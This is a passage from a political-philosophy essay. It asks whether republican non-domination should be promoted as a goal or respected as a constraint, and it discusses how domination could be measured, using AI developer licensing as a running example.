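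Pettit's argument is also limited in how far it applies to an international industry, because the control he demands belongs to citizens, by whom he means adult, able-minded and more or less permanent members of the state. He thinks that, in a sense, a state does not impose its monopoly power on resident foreigners, since they are formally free to leave. A French laboratory seeking an American licence would presumably have an even weaker claim to a share in controlling the licensor. It might still have a complaint about domination if it could not survive without American customers, but that complaint would concern one agent's power over another, not the legitimacy of a state towards its own people.

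## The case for treating non-domination as a constraint

Pettit's account of legitimacy leaves open whether a government may create one unchecked official to prevent two. Other philosophers who object to domination, or to something close to it, give reasons why it may not. They hold that domination is wrong because it violates a claim each person has against others, and nobody has a claim to a low total amount of domination. If the government appointed the land commissioner, it could not justify this to the registrar by telling her that fewer people now had masters. These philosophers disagree about what each person's claim is, what it forbids the state to do and whether anything can override it.

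### A right to be given reasons

The philosopher Rainer Forst (2013) grounds non-domination in a "right to justification", which entitles people to adequate reasons for how others treat them. Adequate reasons must pass two tests, reciprocity and generality. Reciprocity rules out claiming for yourself what you deny to others, or assuming that others share your values and interests. Generality requires reasons that everyone affected could share, given their legitimate interests. A law can pass both tests even if not everyone agrees to it, provided no reasonable citizen could reject it.

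Forst thinks people must also be able to demand the reasons themselves, even when those in power are satisfied that they are acting justifiably. A commissioner with excellent reasons for detaining the registrar would still wrong her if she could not make him state them and answer her objections. In *Noumenal Alienation*, Forst treats the denial of this standing as a form of alienation, in which other people no longer recognise someone as their equal in deciding what they may do to one another.

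Forst's right to justification forbids the state to impose rules or institutions on people who cannot get an adequate justification for them. An AI licensor that kept its criteria secret and gave no reasons for its refusals would breach this right. A licensor that explained its refusals and defended them against challenge might not, even if a refusal cost the developer a great deal of money. Forst gives the worst-off members of society a veto, but only over arrangements that violate their basic standing as equals.

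Forst appears to regard the right as absolute. In *On Rainer Forst's Kantian Republicanism*, Pettit (2024) quotes him as calling it "a categorical right" and finding it hard to imagine a value that could trump it. Pettit replies that mutual respect is a good, and an unusually demanding one, because people respect you only if they would refrain from mistreating you in a wide range of circumstances, even when it would suit them. Someone who promotes respect will therefore behave much as Forst requires. Pettit is also willing to accept that other values might sometimes outweigh respect. If killing one person were the only way to save millions, we might decide that respect for that person should give way, whether we call it a right or a good.

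A defender of Forst could accept a threshold this high and still refuse to subject the registrar to a master for the sake of five farmhands. Pettit's point about demandingness also counts against his own position, because a government that would subject the registrar to a master whenever this benefited more people does not seem to respect her across a wide range of circumstances. Pettit can say that the government fails her in order to respect five others, but Forst objects to that exchange.

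Some of the disagreement is verbal. Forst calls rule arbitrary when nobody can adequately justify it to the people subject to it, whereas Pettit calls power arbitrary when it depends on the will of whoever holds it. Pettit thinks this difference matters little, since putting somebody else in charge is what makes such power unjustifiable. The two definitions could still lead to different conclusions about the commissioner. On Pettit's definition, he dominates the registrar, and we have to decide whether the farmhands' gain makes up for it. On Forst's, a defender of the appointment could claim that he does not dominate her, because the farmhands' freedom justifies his power to her. She is then protected only if she can reasonably reject that justification.

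Pettit suspects that he and Forst disagree more deeply about democracy. He thinks democratic institutions should select arrangements because they promise to protect people from domination, while he suspects Forst thinks arrangements protect people because a democracy selected them. If that is Forst's view, evidence that an unaccountable regulator would reduce domination could never replace a procedure that gave the people being regulated a say.

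### Independence under common laws

Other Kantians begin with Kant's account of law. Kant held that everyone has an innate right to freedom, which Gregory (2023) describes as a right to independence from another person's arbitrary will. Kant added that each person's independence must be able to coexist with everyone else's under a universal law. Pettit (2026) points to two accounts of this kind of view, Arthur Ripstein's *Force and Freedom* (2009) and E. T. Widmer's *Kant's Republic* (2026).

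The condition about coexistence makes independence hard to add up across people, because independence describes how all the members of a society stand towards one another at the same time, under laws that apply to each of them. If a government gives five people security by putting a sixth under an official's discretion, the five do not have independence of the kind Kant meant, because theirs is not compatible with hers. The commissioner therefore replaces one arrangement that fails the condition with another that fails it, rather than adding four units of Kantian freedom.

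On this view, the state may coerce people, but it may not leave anyone subject to another person's choice, no matter who benefits. According to *Redistribution in the Kantian State*, republican readers of Kant agree that people can be free from such subjection only under a suitable public authority. A licensing law that held every developer to the same public rules could be part of such a system. If the licensor decided each case as he pleased, developers would again depend on another's will, which law is supposed to end.

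The Kantian right needs few exceptions because its limits are part of its definition. A law that stops a farmer from evicting people on a whim does not override the farmer's right to independence, since that right does not include a power to rule others. This makes the constraint look firmer than Forst's, but much of the difficulty then lies in deciding which laws are compatible with everyone's independence.

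Kant gave only some citizens a vote. *Kant’s republican account of citizenship* (2025) grants that sexist and classist prejudice shaped this distinction, but argues that Kant drew it to secure a state governed by non-arbitrary laws, and that he was concerned with citizens' ability to contest structures of domination. That would bring him close to Pettit, but it would also make his exclusions harder to defend on his own terms, since the people he left out had a great deal of domination to contest.

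### Complaints about inferiority

In *The Pecking Order* (2023), Kolodny proposes an ideal of non-subordination as a rival to non-domination. He argues that everyone has a claim against standing beneath another person in a social hierarchy. Pettit, a critic of the view, sets it out in detail in his 2026 paper. On this view, you can be someone's inferior because they have power over you, because they have more power than you over third parties, or because others give them more regard than you without good reason.

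Kolodny thinks an inequality matters less, or not at all, when it is brief, confined to a few settings, easy to escape or surrounded by a deeper equality. Bondage and caste have none of these features. Power over a developer's licence applications is confined to one activity, though a developer cannot easily escape it without leaving the industry or the country.

Kolodny denies that a collective body can be anyone's superior, so on his view neither the state nor an AI company can subordinate a person. The people who run it can. To stop officials from becoming citizens' superiors, he proposes that:

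- impersonal reasons justify the power officials have;
- officials use the power only to serve such reasons;
- their decisions apply to themselves as well as to others;
- citizens have an equal opportunity to influence those decisions; and
- officials answer to citizens, without citizens answering in the same way to them.

Because of these conditions, his constraint is not absolute. Kolodny even leaves open the possibility that a state could avoid subordinating its citizens without giving them equal influence.

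Pettit's main criticism is that Kolodny's account can let goodwill remove subordination too easily. For Kolodny, greater power amounts to subordination only when the stronger party uses or endorses it, or the weaker party submits to it. Pettit's example is Torvald and Nora, the married couple in Ibsen's *A Doll's House*. He argues that if the law gives Torvald power over Nora, but Torvald has only goodwill towards her and regrets having that power, Kolodny has no subordination left to object to. The same might be true if a commissioner wished he had no power over the registrar and she paid him no attention, though republicans would still say that he dominates her.

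Kolodny can reply that a commissioner whose decisions nobody can appeal is not accountable to citizens, however well he behaves. But Pettit finds it unclear whether Kolodny wants a constitution to enforce his conditions or merely thinks that officials ought to follow them. If the latter, the registrar again depends on the commissioner's good character. In *What Is the Point of Nondomination?*, Cass (2023) offers a way to keep Kolodny's emphasis on equality without this problem. Cass keeps the demand to protect people from domination, but argues that its point is to give them a civic status as equals, not to make them free.

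### Non-domination without consequentialism

The political theorist Cillian McBride works within Pettit's own theory, whereas Forst, the Kantians and Kolodny start from rival foundations. In *Freedom as non-domination*, McBride (2015) distinguishes the ideal of non-domination from Pettit's account of democracy and from the consequentialism that frames both. He argues that the ideal needs the account of democracy, because people are secure against the state only if they control it, but suggests that it might be better without the consequentialism.

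One of McBride's reasons is that Pettit already relies on a constraint. In *Just Freedom* (2014), Pettit assumes that "the expressive egalitarian constraint always applies", meaning that no proposal deserves support unless it treats everyone as an equal and nobody as special. McBride thinks this limits policy absolutely, much as a Kantian principle would. He also doubts that talk of promoting freedom adds much when Pettit does not try to quantify freedom and relies on the eyeball test, which a Kantian could use just as well.

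McBride also worries that a theory guided only by the good of non-domination will miss things that matter. In an example he borrows from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, an unfair contest gives the winners honours or pleasanter lives but no power over the losers. A contractualist theory, which asks what principles people could justify to one another, might make non-domination one of several primary goods. McBride raises this possibility without defending it.

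His proposal may protect the registrar less than it first appears to. The absolute constraint he finds in Pettit concerns equality, and a government could claim to treat six people as equals by counting each of them once, which gives five against one. If equality instead means that all six must have the same civic status, the government fails to satisfy it whether or not it appoints the commissioner. Putting non-domination on a list of primary goods does not by itself make it a constraint either, because a society can trade one primary good against another.

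Utilitarians are often accused of ignoring the separateness of persons by adding benefits together as if society were one large individual. McBride defends Pettit against the same charge by replying that Pettit wants to maximise the freedom of distinct people. This distinguishes Pettit's view from a crude sum of happiness, but a policy that frees as many distinct people as possible can still sacrifice the registrar, who is a distinct person too.

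### Paternalism and the state's good intentions

An earlier critic, the philosopher Carla Saenz, argued in *Republicanism: An Unattractive Version of Liberalism* (*ethic@*, 2008) that Pettit's theory excuses the state too easily when it interferes with people for their own good. She focuses on the definition of arbitrary power in his 1997 book, under which interference is not arbitrary if something forces it to track the relevant interests and ideas of the person who suffers it. On her reading, a government could ban fizzy drinks and make everyone exercise for an hour a day without dominating anybody, because both are good for people. She adds that colonial authorities in Latin America told native people, and eventually convinced them, that imposing a new religion served their interests.

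Pettit did require, as a safeguard, that people always be able to contest the interference. Saenz replies that people sometimes fail to contest domination because they wrongly believe it benefits them.

Saenz thinks consequentialism makes this problem worse, though she does not see it as the root. She asks what the state may not do if its task is to promote non-domination as far as possible. Pettit conceded that if promoting non-domination required arrangements that repelled our moral sense, we might doubt the ideal or that the state should promote it, but he answered that the ideal fits our considered moral judgements. Saenz objects that he asserts this without showing why promoting non-domination would never require such arrangements. She expects that any convincing explanation would need principles that no greater goal can override.

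Her last argument uses Pettit's standard against him. He held that a person is not free if a master's interference is merely improbable, because the law must put it out of the master's reach. Saenz infers that only a theory with constraints can protect people in this way. The inference is doubtful, because courts, elections and divided powers, rather than moral rules, put interference out of an official's reach, and a consequentialist can support those institutions. Saenz herself says that no moral theory can prevent people from doing what it forbids. Her argument is better read as a warning that people who believe in exceptions will build institutions that allow for them.

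Pettit's later work gives part of an answer, although the sources that discuss the change connect it with other concerns. McBride reports that by 2012 Pettit defined domination as exposure to uncontrolled interference, with no reference to the person's interests. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as clearer wording for what he had always meant, and says that some passages in the 1997 book may have accidentally suggested otherwise. Either way, good intentions are not enough to avoid dominating someone. If Bob had taken the keys to Andrea's alcohol cupboard out of concern for her health but without her instructions, he would have dominated her even if he was right about her drinking.

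This deals with the paternalist ruler who answers to nobody, but not the elected one. A legislature under proper popular control could still ban fizzy drinks without dominating anyone. Saenz accepts that giving up consequentialism would not solve the problem, and a constraint against domination would not stop this legislature either. People who object to the ban need to appeal to another value, such as being left alone.

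### Why not minimise?

Suppose the farmhands ask why the government will not appoint the commissioner. The appointment could cut domination by four-fifths, yet the government refuses because it objects to domination. The refusal can seem to make sense only if the government cares more about its own innocence than about anyone's freedom.

One reply is to compare the constraint to a promise. If you have promised to meet a friend, you have a reason to turn up, but not a reason to break your promise so that five strangers will keep theirs. Your reason comes from what you owe your friend, and it would be odd to accuse you of caring too little about promises. Similarly, on Forst's and Kant's views, the government owes it to the registrar not to subject her to a master, and this duty does not require it to reduce the number of masters in the world. The comparison shows that a constraint can be coherent,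 but not that domination resembles promise-breaking. The farmhands may have a claim on their government, whereas the strangers have no claim on you.

Another reply is that the appointment would change everyone's status. If a government may put the registrar under a master for other people's benefit, it may do the same to anyone when enough others would benefit, including the farmhands once they are free. This is a real harm, but a government that pursues non-domination as a goal could count it too, and might then refuse the appointment on those grounds. The farmhands could also point out that a status protecting them from such use does them little good if it leaves them at the mercy of their landlords.

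The government also uses the registrar as a means, since it needs power over her only because she keeps the records that will free the farmhands. McBride notes the affinity between Kant's rule against treating people merely as means and the republican horror of being subject to another's will. An applicant for an AI licence is usually in a different position, because the licensor's power concerns what the applicant may do to other people, and the government is not using one developer to get at somebody else's wrongdoing. The objection that the government is using people therefore applies less naturally to licensing than to the commissioner, although an unchecked licensor would still dominate the developer.

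Kolodny's idea of complaints supports the refusal less directly. He organises political philosophy around the complaints people can make against agents for what they do or fail to do. Only individuals can have such complaints, and in this case six people do. If we compare their complaints one pair at a time, the registrar's is as grave as each farmhand's, so the comparison favours neither side. To favour the registrar, someone has to show that a complaint about what the government did to her outweighs a complaint about what it failed to prevent.

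### Private masters and the state's omissions

All the positions described here go beyond restricting the state's own conduct. A constraint on that conduct alone would let the farmers go on as before. Kolodny thinks the state must avoid causing objectionable hierarchies among its citizens and must also prevent or undo them, and he mentions protections in marriage and employment and action against caste. Forst's principle covers every social relation, including that between farmer and farmhand. He distinguishes fundamental justice, which gives people institutions through which they can demand justification, from maximal justice, in which they have used those institutions to make the whole of society justifiable. McBride wants a concern with how important goods are distributed, even where the distribution doesn't affect anyone's power over anyone else.

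Kantians disagree about whether a right to independence can ground a duty to support the poor. *Redistribution in the Kantian State* defends the republican reading against the sceptics.

A duty to protect brings back the problem of trade-offs, because the government now owes something to the farmhands as well as to the registrar. The usual solution is to have the government protect people only by means that do not breach the constraint. It could give the farmhands secure leases or pay for other housing. A government worried about developers' power over small businesses could require companies to give notice before withdrawing a model, without giving anybody unchecked power over licences. Real governments usually have such alternatives, although the commissioner example rules them out.

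When there are no alternatives, the constraint comes first only if what the state does is worse than what it allows. That is plausible for a private person who comes across a stranger in trouble, but a state has made many of the rules that put people in trouble. Ibsen's Torvald has power over his wife because law or custom gives it to him. In the farmhands example, the farmer can evict a man because tenancy law allows it, and the police will help if the man will not leave. In Pettit's account, people sometimes complain that the state's laws on the family, employment or companies are inadequate, and sometimes that the state fails to repair a disadvantage that nature or culture created. In the second kind of case, the state may be a bystander with the power to help, and nobody may be to blame.

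Some kinds of private domination are hard to trace to any single person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on domination describes labour republicans who objected that workers could choose between bosses but had to have one, because a few people owned the land and tools. Before a worker takes a job, no particular boss dominates her. But someone who sees the state as the author of property law could still say that the state has left her no way to avoid a master.

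Defenders of the constraint could hold the state responsible only for power that its own officials exercise, but the constraint would then protect the registrar and not the farmhands. They could also hold it responsible for private power that its laws create. That would protect the farmhands, but the government would then breach the constraint whether or not it appoints the commissioner. The choice matters for AI too, because a government that declines to license developers may still uphold the contracts that let them cut off their customers at will.

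### When every option breaches the constraint

Constraints that only forbid actions rarely conflict, because an agent can satisfy all of them by doing nothing. Conflicts appear when the agent also has duties to act, or is already violating a constraint. Most governments are in both situations, because they owe people protection and inherit laws and offices that leave some people subject to unchecked power. For example, abolishing an unaccountable security agency overnight might put others at the mercy of whoever took its place.

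Gregory explains that some critics of republicanism go further and claim that a state's power to intervene necessarily dominates its citizens. Pettit denies this. If the critics were right, the constraint would seem to forbid having a state at all. Kantians can partly reply that people cannot be independent of one another without a state, so abolishing it would not satisfy the constraint either.

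Forst's veto does not settle the conflict between the farmhands and the registrar. The registrar can object that the appointment gives her a master for other people's benefit, and the farmhands can object that refusing it leaves them with masters. If both objections concern basic standing and are equally grave, the veto blocks both options. Forst could respond that all six should have an equal say in a procedure that decides between the options. This would treat them all with respect, but the losing side would still have a master.

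Defenders of the constraint could make it less demanding. Pettit's distinction between domination of a choice and domination of a person could help, though he does not use it for this purpose. A constraint might only forbid the state from dominating people in their basic liberties, and allow officials some loosely controlled discretion over lesser matters. Kolodny's tempering conditions could have a similar effect. A government could then often comply, and an AI licensor with imperfect oversight would not automatically breach the constraint. However, defenders would then have to argue about what counts as a basic liberty and how much oversight is enough.

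When a breach is unavoidable, a defender of the constraint can still compare options without summing the domination that different people suffer. Suppose we could score the gravity of domination from 0 to 10. One reform would leave one person under an official's power at a gravity of 9, and another would leave four people at a gravity of 4 each. The totals are 9 and 16, so a government that minimises the sum chooses the first reform, while one that minimises the largest individual complaint chooses the second, because nobody's complaint there is above 4.

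A government can refuse to add up different people's complaints and still trade one person's subjection for another's. If it always minimised the gravest complaint, it would put the registrar under a power of gravity 4 to rescue one farmhand from a power of gravity 9. It would still be pursuing a goal, but measuring success differently. Someone who accepts the constraint can use the comparison only to choose among options that all breach it, and even then she needs evidence of how grave each person's subjection would be.

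## How domination would be counted

A government that treats non-domination as a goal has to compare amounts of domination all the time, because it cannot reduce domination without some idea of what would count as less. If it treats non-domination as a constraint, it needs to compare them only when every option breaches the constraint. Republican theorists accept that domination comes in degrees. Pettit sets out the ways it varies partly to answer the English philosopher William Paley, who complained in 1785 that the republican idea made freedom all or nothing.

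### The parts of a measure

Pettit's intensity and extent describe one agent's power over one person. A total for a whole society also has to register how many people live under such power, and for how long. One simple way to combine all this is

D = Σᵢ Σⱼ (uᵢⱼ × sᵢⱼ × cᵢⱼ × tᵢⱼ)

where D is total domination, i stands for each person in turn and j for each agent with power over that person. The other letters describe j's power over i:

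- u is how unchecked the power is, from 0 (i, or rules i can enforce, fully control it) to 1 (j can use it at will and at no cost);
- s is how severe the possible interference is, from 0 to 10;
- c is the share of i's important choices that the power covers, from 0 to 1;
- t is how long the power lasts, in years.

The formula is only an illustration, but it shows what a promoter would have to estimate. A farmer who can evict a farmhand at will might score 1 × 6 × 0.5 × 10, or 30 over ten years. If a tribunal has to approve evictions but approves most of them, u might fall from 1 to 0.5 and the score to 15.

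Because the formula multiplies its parts, the score is zero if any part is zero. This suits the republican idea, since a court that could jail you for life does not dominate you if its power is fully controlled. But multiplying also lets a milder power score higher if it covers more choices, whereas Pettit ranked intensity ahead of extent. If one worker is subject to a boss's power of intensity 8 (u × s) over a tenth of her choices, and another to a power of intensity 2 over half of his, the formula gives them 0.8 and 1 a year. It therefore counts the second worker as more dominated, while Pettit's ranking counts the first.

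In his 2024 essay on republican freedom, Pettit lists five ways the domination of a single choice can vary. Three fit the formula easily. The agent may be able to remove an option or only make it more burdensome, may have this power because of a chance opportunity (as a mugger does) or a lasting inequality, and may face more or fewer obstacles to using it. A fourth is whether the agent ever interferes, which republicans don't consider necessary for domination.

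The fifth is awkward because Pettit says an agent's ability to interfere may vary with how congenial the agent finds intrusion. If a master scores lower for being gentle, the measure counts the goodwill republicans wanted to exclude. Simpson (2017), in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, notes that Pettit has elsewhere counted an inner check only if it disables the agent, as a phobia would. The measure would need the same restriction.

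Summing over pairs also raises the question of how to count someone with several masters. If any one of five inspectors can close a shop, the formula counts five powers over the shopkeeper. If they can act only together, they are one agent and it counts one. This seems partly right, because in the first case she has five people to keep happy, but it also means that five petty inspectors can count for more than one ruthless one. We could count only the most serious power over each choice, but then adding a sixth inspector would not change the total.

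According to Cotton's *Lovett's Conception of Non-Domination and Its Implications for Distributive Justice*, Lovett thinks one party dominates another only if they are in a social relationship, the weaker party would lose a lot by leaving, and the stronger party's power is arbitrary. So a boss does not dominate an employee who is rich enough to walk out, however hard the employee works at pleasing him. Pettit's two dimensions leave out the difficulty of leaving, so the formula would need a fifth number for how much the weaker party would lose by leaving. For Lovett, two parties are in a social relationship when the best thing for one to do depends on what the other does or is likely to do. Someone buying a newspaper at a busy station is not in one with the seller, because neither can change the price by being pleasant or rude.

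### Three ways of adding

In *A General Theory of Domination and Justice* (2010), Lovett uses this definition to state a goal. As quoted in the Basic Income Earth Network's 2012 notice of the book, societies are just to the extent that they are organised to "minimize the expected sum total domination experienced by their (present and future) members", with each member's domination counting equally. This is the plain sum, and "expected" means that possible domination is weighted by its probability.

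Lovett thinks the principle supports an unconditional basic income, because people who can live without a job can leave a boss who has arbitrary power over them. Lovett made the same argument earlier in *Domination and Distributive Justice* (2009). Cotton objects that banning employment contracts that create such power would serve the principle equally well, so we need some other value to choose between the two policies. But any goal can produce ties, so the objection troubles only someone who thinks that minimising domination settles every question of distribution, and most republicans don't think that.

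One alternative to the plain sum gives priority to the most dominated. Its absolute form, called leximin when applied to well-being, helps the worst-off person first, then the second worst-off, and so on, however small the gain and however much others lose. *On the possibility of non-aggregative priority for the worst off* calls both this and the plain total implausible extremes, and describes an intermediate view that gives benefits to the worse off more weight, but not unlimited weight. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* defines that kind of priority as a sum in which each extra unit of well-being counts for less the better off a person is. Domination is bad, so each extra unit must instead count for more the more dominated a person is. Squaring the scores before adding them is an easy way to do this.

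A third approach is to consider only people who have less protection than Pettit's eyeball test requires, and either add up their shortfalls or count the people.

Two hypothetical societies, Northland and Southland, have five people each. Each person has a domination score from 0 to 10, and anyone scoring 2 or less is adequately protected. In Northland the scores are 9, 1, 1, 1 and 1. In Southland everybody scores 3.

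| Rule | Northland | Southland | Less dominated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 13 | 15 | Northland |
| Absolute priority (highest score) | 9 | 3 | Southland |
| Weighted priority (sum of squares) | 85 | 45 | Southland |
| Total shortfall (excess above 2) | 7 | 5 | Southland |
| Number without adequate protection | 1 | 5 | Northland |

The person in Northland with a score of 9 may be close to a slave, and nobody in Southland is, so many people will prefer Southland. But absolute priority would also rank a society in which all five people scored 8 above Northland, because that society's worst-off member is slightly better protected. Weighted priority would not, because the sum of squares there is 320.

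The choice of rule also depends on the scale. Domination has no natural unit, and nobody can show that a score of 9 is nine times as bad as a score of 1. Scoring slavery at 81 instead of 9 would make the plain sum start to behave like weighted priority. Lovett's instruction to count each member's domination equally does not prevent this. It rules out counting one person for more than another, but it doesn't specify how much worse a slave's condition is than a nervous tenant's.

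Pettit would avoid much of this arithmetic. He rejects measuring a person's freedom by the "quantum" of undominated choice she enjoys, because free persons would then no longer be equally free, and the republican tradition took that equality to be part of being a free person. He adds that the quantum is hard to measure. He prefers to apply the eyeball test to both the range of protected choices and how well they are protected. Other republicans, including Lovett, have tried to solve the measurement problem directly.

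Pettit's approach helps more in judging whether one person has enough protection than in comparing two societies where different people lack it. Someone who prefers Southland to Northland on Pettit's behalf still has to say whether five moderate shortfalls in protection are better than a single severe one.

### Power that exists and power that may come

The formula deliberately leaves out the probability that an agent will use its power. This follows Pettit's distinction between agents that already have power over you and agents that may come to have it. The first dominate you however unlikely they are to act, while the second should concern you only to the extent that they are likely to gain that power. An agent that exists but still lacks the means to interfere belongs to the second group.

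Probability still matters when an agent already has the power to interfere. Pettit grants that you will presumably worry more about a master as he becomes more likely to turn hostile. But he argues that an existing master gives you two grounds for concern, the risk that he will interfere and the fact that you are in his power. The second remains even if the risk is almost nil.

The distinction concerns what domination is, but a government promoting non-domination must choose between policies that leave some domination in place now and policies that risk more of it later. In the earlier example, a land commissioner with unchecked power over the village registrar would free five farmhands. In a variant, fifty tenants in a neighbouring valley are secure now, but there is a 20 per cent chance that a land company will buy the valley and become their master. The government could prevent the purchase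 for certain by giving the commissioner unchecked power over eight people. All the cases of domination would be equally grave and last equally long.

Under Lovett's expected sum, the government should appoint the commissioner, because a 20 per cent risk to fifty people amounts to ten expected cases of domination, which is more than the eight present cases. A government that counted each present case one and a half times would refuse, because the eight cases would then count as twelve. One that gave present domination absolute priority would refuse even if the risk to the valley were 99 per cent.

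All three policies respect Pettit's distinction. They treat the eight as people who would have a master and the fifty as people who would only risk having one, and they give that risk more weight as it becomes more probable. They differ in how much weight they give it relative to actual domination, which the distinction does not settle. If the company does buy the valley, the fifty will be in its power in exactly the same way, so Pettit's emphasis on the special wrong of being in someone's power is not a reason to give the eight extra weight. A promoter who gives less weight to future domination therefore needs another reason, either that it lies in the future or that the estimate of 20 per cent is doubtful. The second reason is more defensible, but its strength depends on how good the evidence is.

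### Does everybody dominate everybody?

The distinction between existing and possible agents is also needed to answer the most serious objection to any count of domination. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the political theorist Keith Dowding named it the coalition problem. For anything you might do, some group of other people could stop you if they joined forces. If the ability to stop you is enough for domination, all these groups dominate you. In a village of eleven people, the other ten can form 1,013 different groups of two or more, and each would add a pair to the sum. The total would be enormous, and laws that restrained a few powerful individuals would barely change it.

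Simpson develops the problem with two cases. In both, any two of three Masters can interfere with a Slave, but none can do so alone. In the first case, one Master is eager to interfere and the other two are benevolent. The Slave is clearly at the mercy of the benevolent two, because if either changed her mind, the interference would happen. In the second case, all three are benevolent. Simpson argues that the Slave is still dominated, because it would still be prudent for him to ingratiate himself with the Masters, and only their own wills stop them from interfering.

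Simpson gives the example of a Dalit, a member of the lowest group in the Indian caste order, who draws water from a well that upper castes also use. He is strong enough to fend off any single attacker, but if an angry Brahmin looks for someone to help attack him, his safety depends on the bystanders refusing. Later, every villager sincerely comes to reject the caste system, and he draws his water without worry. Only the villagers' convictions have changed, and Pettit says that a free person must not depend on other people's goodwill. Simpson concludes that republicans must say the Dalit is still dominated, and so is everyone else who lives among other people. He also rejects the fallback of maximising the number of free people, arguing that the number is zero because even kings and generals are vulnerable to conspiracies.

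Kolodny makes a similar argument. He asks whether you would be interfered with if every other will, corporate or artificial, willed it, and thinks the answer is quite plausibly yes. Pettit says it is clearly no, citing his 2019 reply with Lovett. He argues that people who might come together to interfere with you are not yet an agent able to do so. An agent also has power only if it is aware of it. Even people who would each gladly attack you do not yet dominate you as a group if none of them realises that the others would help.

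A group dominates when its members know they can count on one another. Pettit's example is a café full of hostile racists, each of whom knows the rest would back him if he told you to get out. Lovett calls such a group a latent team, meaning that its members have solved, or are about to solve, the problem of coordinating. The Stanford Encyclopedia contrasts a professor facing a class with a homeless man who walks into an expensive restaurant to use the lavatory. The students could in some sense drive the professor out, but a student who charged the lectern could not expect the others to follow. The diners and staff can expect one another's support in removing the homeless man.

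This reply makes the count workable, since most of the 1,013 groups drop out of it. But the measure then has to include what people expect of one another, which is harder to observe than what the law allows. The reply also implies, uncomfortably, that one benevolent master dominates but three benevolent masters who could only act together may not. Pettit can defend the difference because the single master needs nobody's cooperation, whereas each of the three cannot act alone and has no reason to think the others would join in. Still, their good character may be the only thing that keeps the three from expecting one another's help.

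Kolodny objects that a group's ignorance of its own power is hardly an external constraint and that the power is likely to come to light. Pettit grants the second point but takes it to mean that domination is likely to arise, not that it already exists. The measure would therefore count a coalition that could easily form as probable future domination instead of present domination. How much it counts depends on the relative weight of the two, which Pettit's distinction leaves open.

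The second part of the objection concerns the public. Pettit thinks citizens avoid domination by the state only if together they can check it. Simpson argues that a people strong enough to check the state must be strong enough to dominate any one citizen. Protesters who fill the streets against a government may have no leader and no agreed plan. If such an unorganised crowd is powerful enough to control a state, it seems arbitrary to say that it is too weak to dominate a person.

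Pettit answers that the people are a team with a few ready-made plans, such as voting and contesting decisions in court, and cannot make whatever plans they like. Drivers who follow the rules of the road avoid collisions together, but they have no plan for attacking cyclists together. Kolodny suggests that the people need only stop checking the state, which would then attack the individual on their behalf. Pettit replies that having a plan for checking the state does not give them a plan for ceasing to check it.

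The answer is convincing for a public that isn't hostile to any particular group, but weaker where a majority despises a minority and everyone knows it, because by Pettit's own café example such a majority may be a latent team. A count of public domination therefore can't treat every democratic electorate as scoring zero.

### The general with the missiles

The philosopher Gerald Gaus raised a different objection to the measure. *Freedom as non-domination, robustness, and distant threats*, a reply to him, quotes his example of a former Soviet general who kept a battery of nuclear missiles in working order as a hobby during the 1990s. Gaus knew nothing of him, and the general never changed any of Gaus's options. Gaus accepts that he was a little less secure than he thought, but finds it absurd to say that he was less free and that he became freer when the general gave up the missiles.

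The coalition reply doesn't help here, because the general is one person who exists, knows what he has and can use it. Lovett's definition does exclude him, because people don't adjust their behaviour to a man they have never heard of and so are not in a social relationship with him. But the reply to Gaus rules out excluding him on that ground, since people can be at someone's mercy without knowing it, as victims of hidden manipulation are. Anyone who learned of the missiles would have a reason to start humouring the general.

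The condition that excludes the general also excludes a case Cotton describes, in which a factory dumps waste on a poor farmer's land. The farmer cannot bribe, shame or sue the owner, so nothing the farmer does affects what the owner does. On Lovett's definition, the owner and the farmer are therefore not in a social relationship, and the factory does not dominate the farmer, however unconstrained its power is. Lovett could say that the pollution is unjust for another reason, but Cotton thinks it odd for a theory of justice to leave the pollution out.

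The reply to Gaus instead accepts that the general makes people less free, and argues that this loss of freedom is informative because it shows that somebody has failed to regulate weapons, enforce treaties or track nuclear material, much as a positive medical test points to an illness. The paper counts a distant threat only if it comes from someone's intentional action, affects people's standing as citizens, and is possible within something like existing social arrangements. The political theorist Paul Sagar had extended Gaus's argument to markets, where the oil producers' organisation OPEC could sharply raise prices and hurt people all over the world. The paper also accepts that such power makes people unfree, and treats this as a reason to regulate global markets.

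This is a reasonable defence of the word "unfree", but a weaker defence of adding up the scores. If the general's missiles could reach a million people, and each scored 10 for a year, he would contribute 10 million points. A hundred thousand workers at the mercy of their bosses, with a score of 5 each, would contribute 500,000. A government minimising the plain sum would treat the general as a problem twenty times larger, even if the chance of a launch were close to zero and the bosses interfered every day. Giving priority to the most dominated people would also put the general first.

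The promoter could multiply every score by the chance that the agent will act, but then the kindly master, the case republicans started from, would score almost nothing. A compromise is to give each existing power a fixed score plus a further score that rises with the chance of its use, which matches Pettit's two grounds for concern. Someone would then have to choose the size of the fixed part. If it is large, the general still accounts for most of the total, and if it is small, people again count as free mainly because the powerful have goodwill towards them.

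The paper ends by noting a tension in the theory. The arrangements that would protect people robustly against distant threats are detailed and partly global, and the more of them a society entrenches, the less its citizens can decide for themselves. By Pettit's standards, that makes the state less legitimate. Counting only the threats removed would leave out this loss of legitimacy.

### Would counting interference give the same answer?

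A different challenge is that counting domination adds nothing, even though domination is bad and a government could count it. The philosophers Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer defend "pure negative freedom", the view that only physical prevention makes a person unfree. They agree that republican freedom is a different concept, but say that the difference does not affect judgments about how free a person or a society is, or about how to promote freedom. Carter calls this the equivalent-judgments thesis.

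The thesis is less strange than it looks, because pure negative freedom covers combinations of actions. A worker whose boss will fire her for criticising the government can criticise it or keep her job, but not both, so the threat makes her less free on Carter's view as well as on Pettit's. A master's unused power also matters, because it makes his slave less likely to be able to do various things without being stopped.

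In his doctoral thesis, *The Republican Dilemma*, Moen (2020) argues that Carter is right about Pettit's version of republican freedom, because a state that gives people the protection against uninstructed interference that Pettit requires also promotes pure negative freedom. Moen thinks republicans can avoid this result only by narrowing the range of interference that counts as making people unfree. They would have to exempt interference that turns people into citizens committed to defending one another's remaining freedom. That freedom would be smaller but more secure. Promoting it, however, would mean shaping people's preferences to a degree that Moen thinks incompatible with the variety of ways of life in modern societies. He concludes that republicans can either accept pluralism and end up promoting pure negative freedom, or keep a distinctive ideal that most modern people would find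 unattractive.

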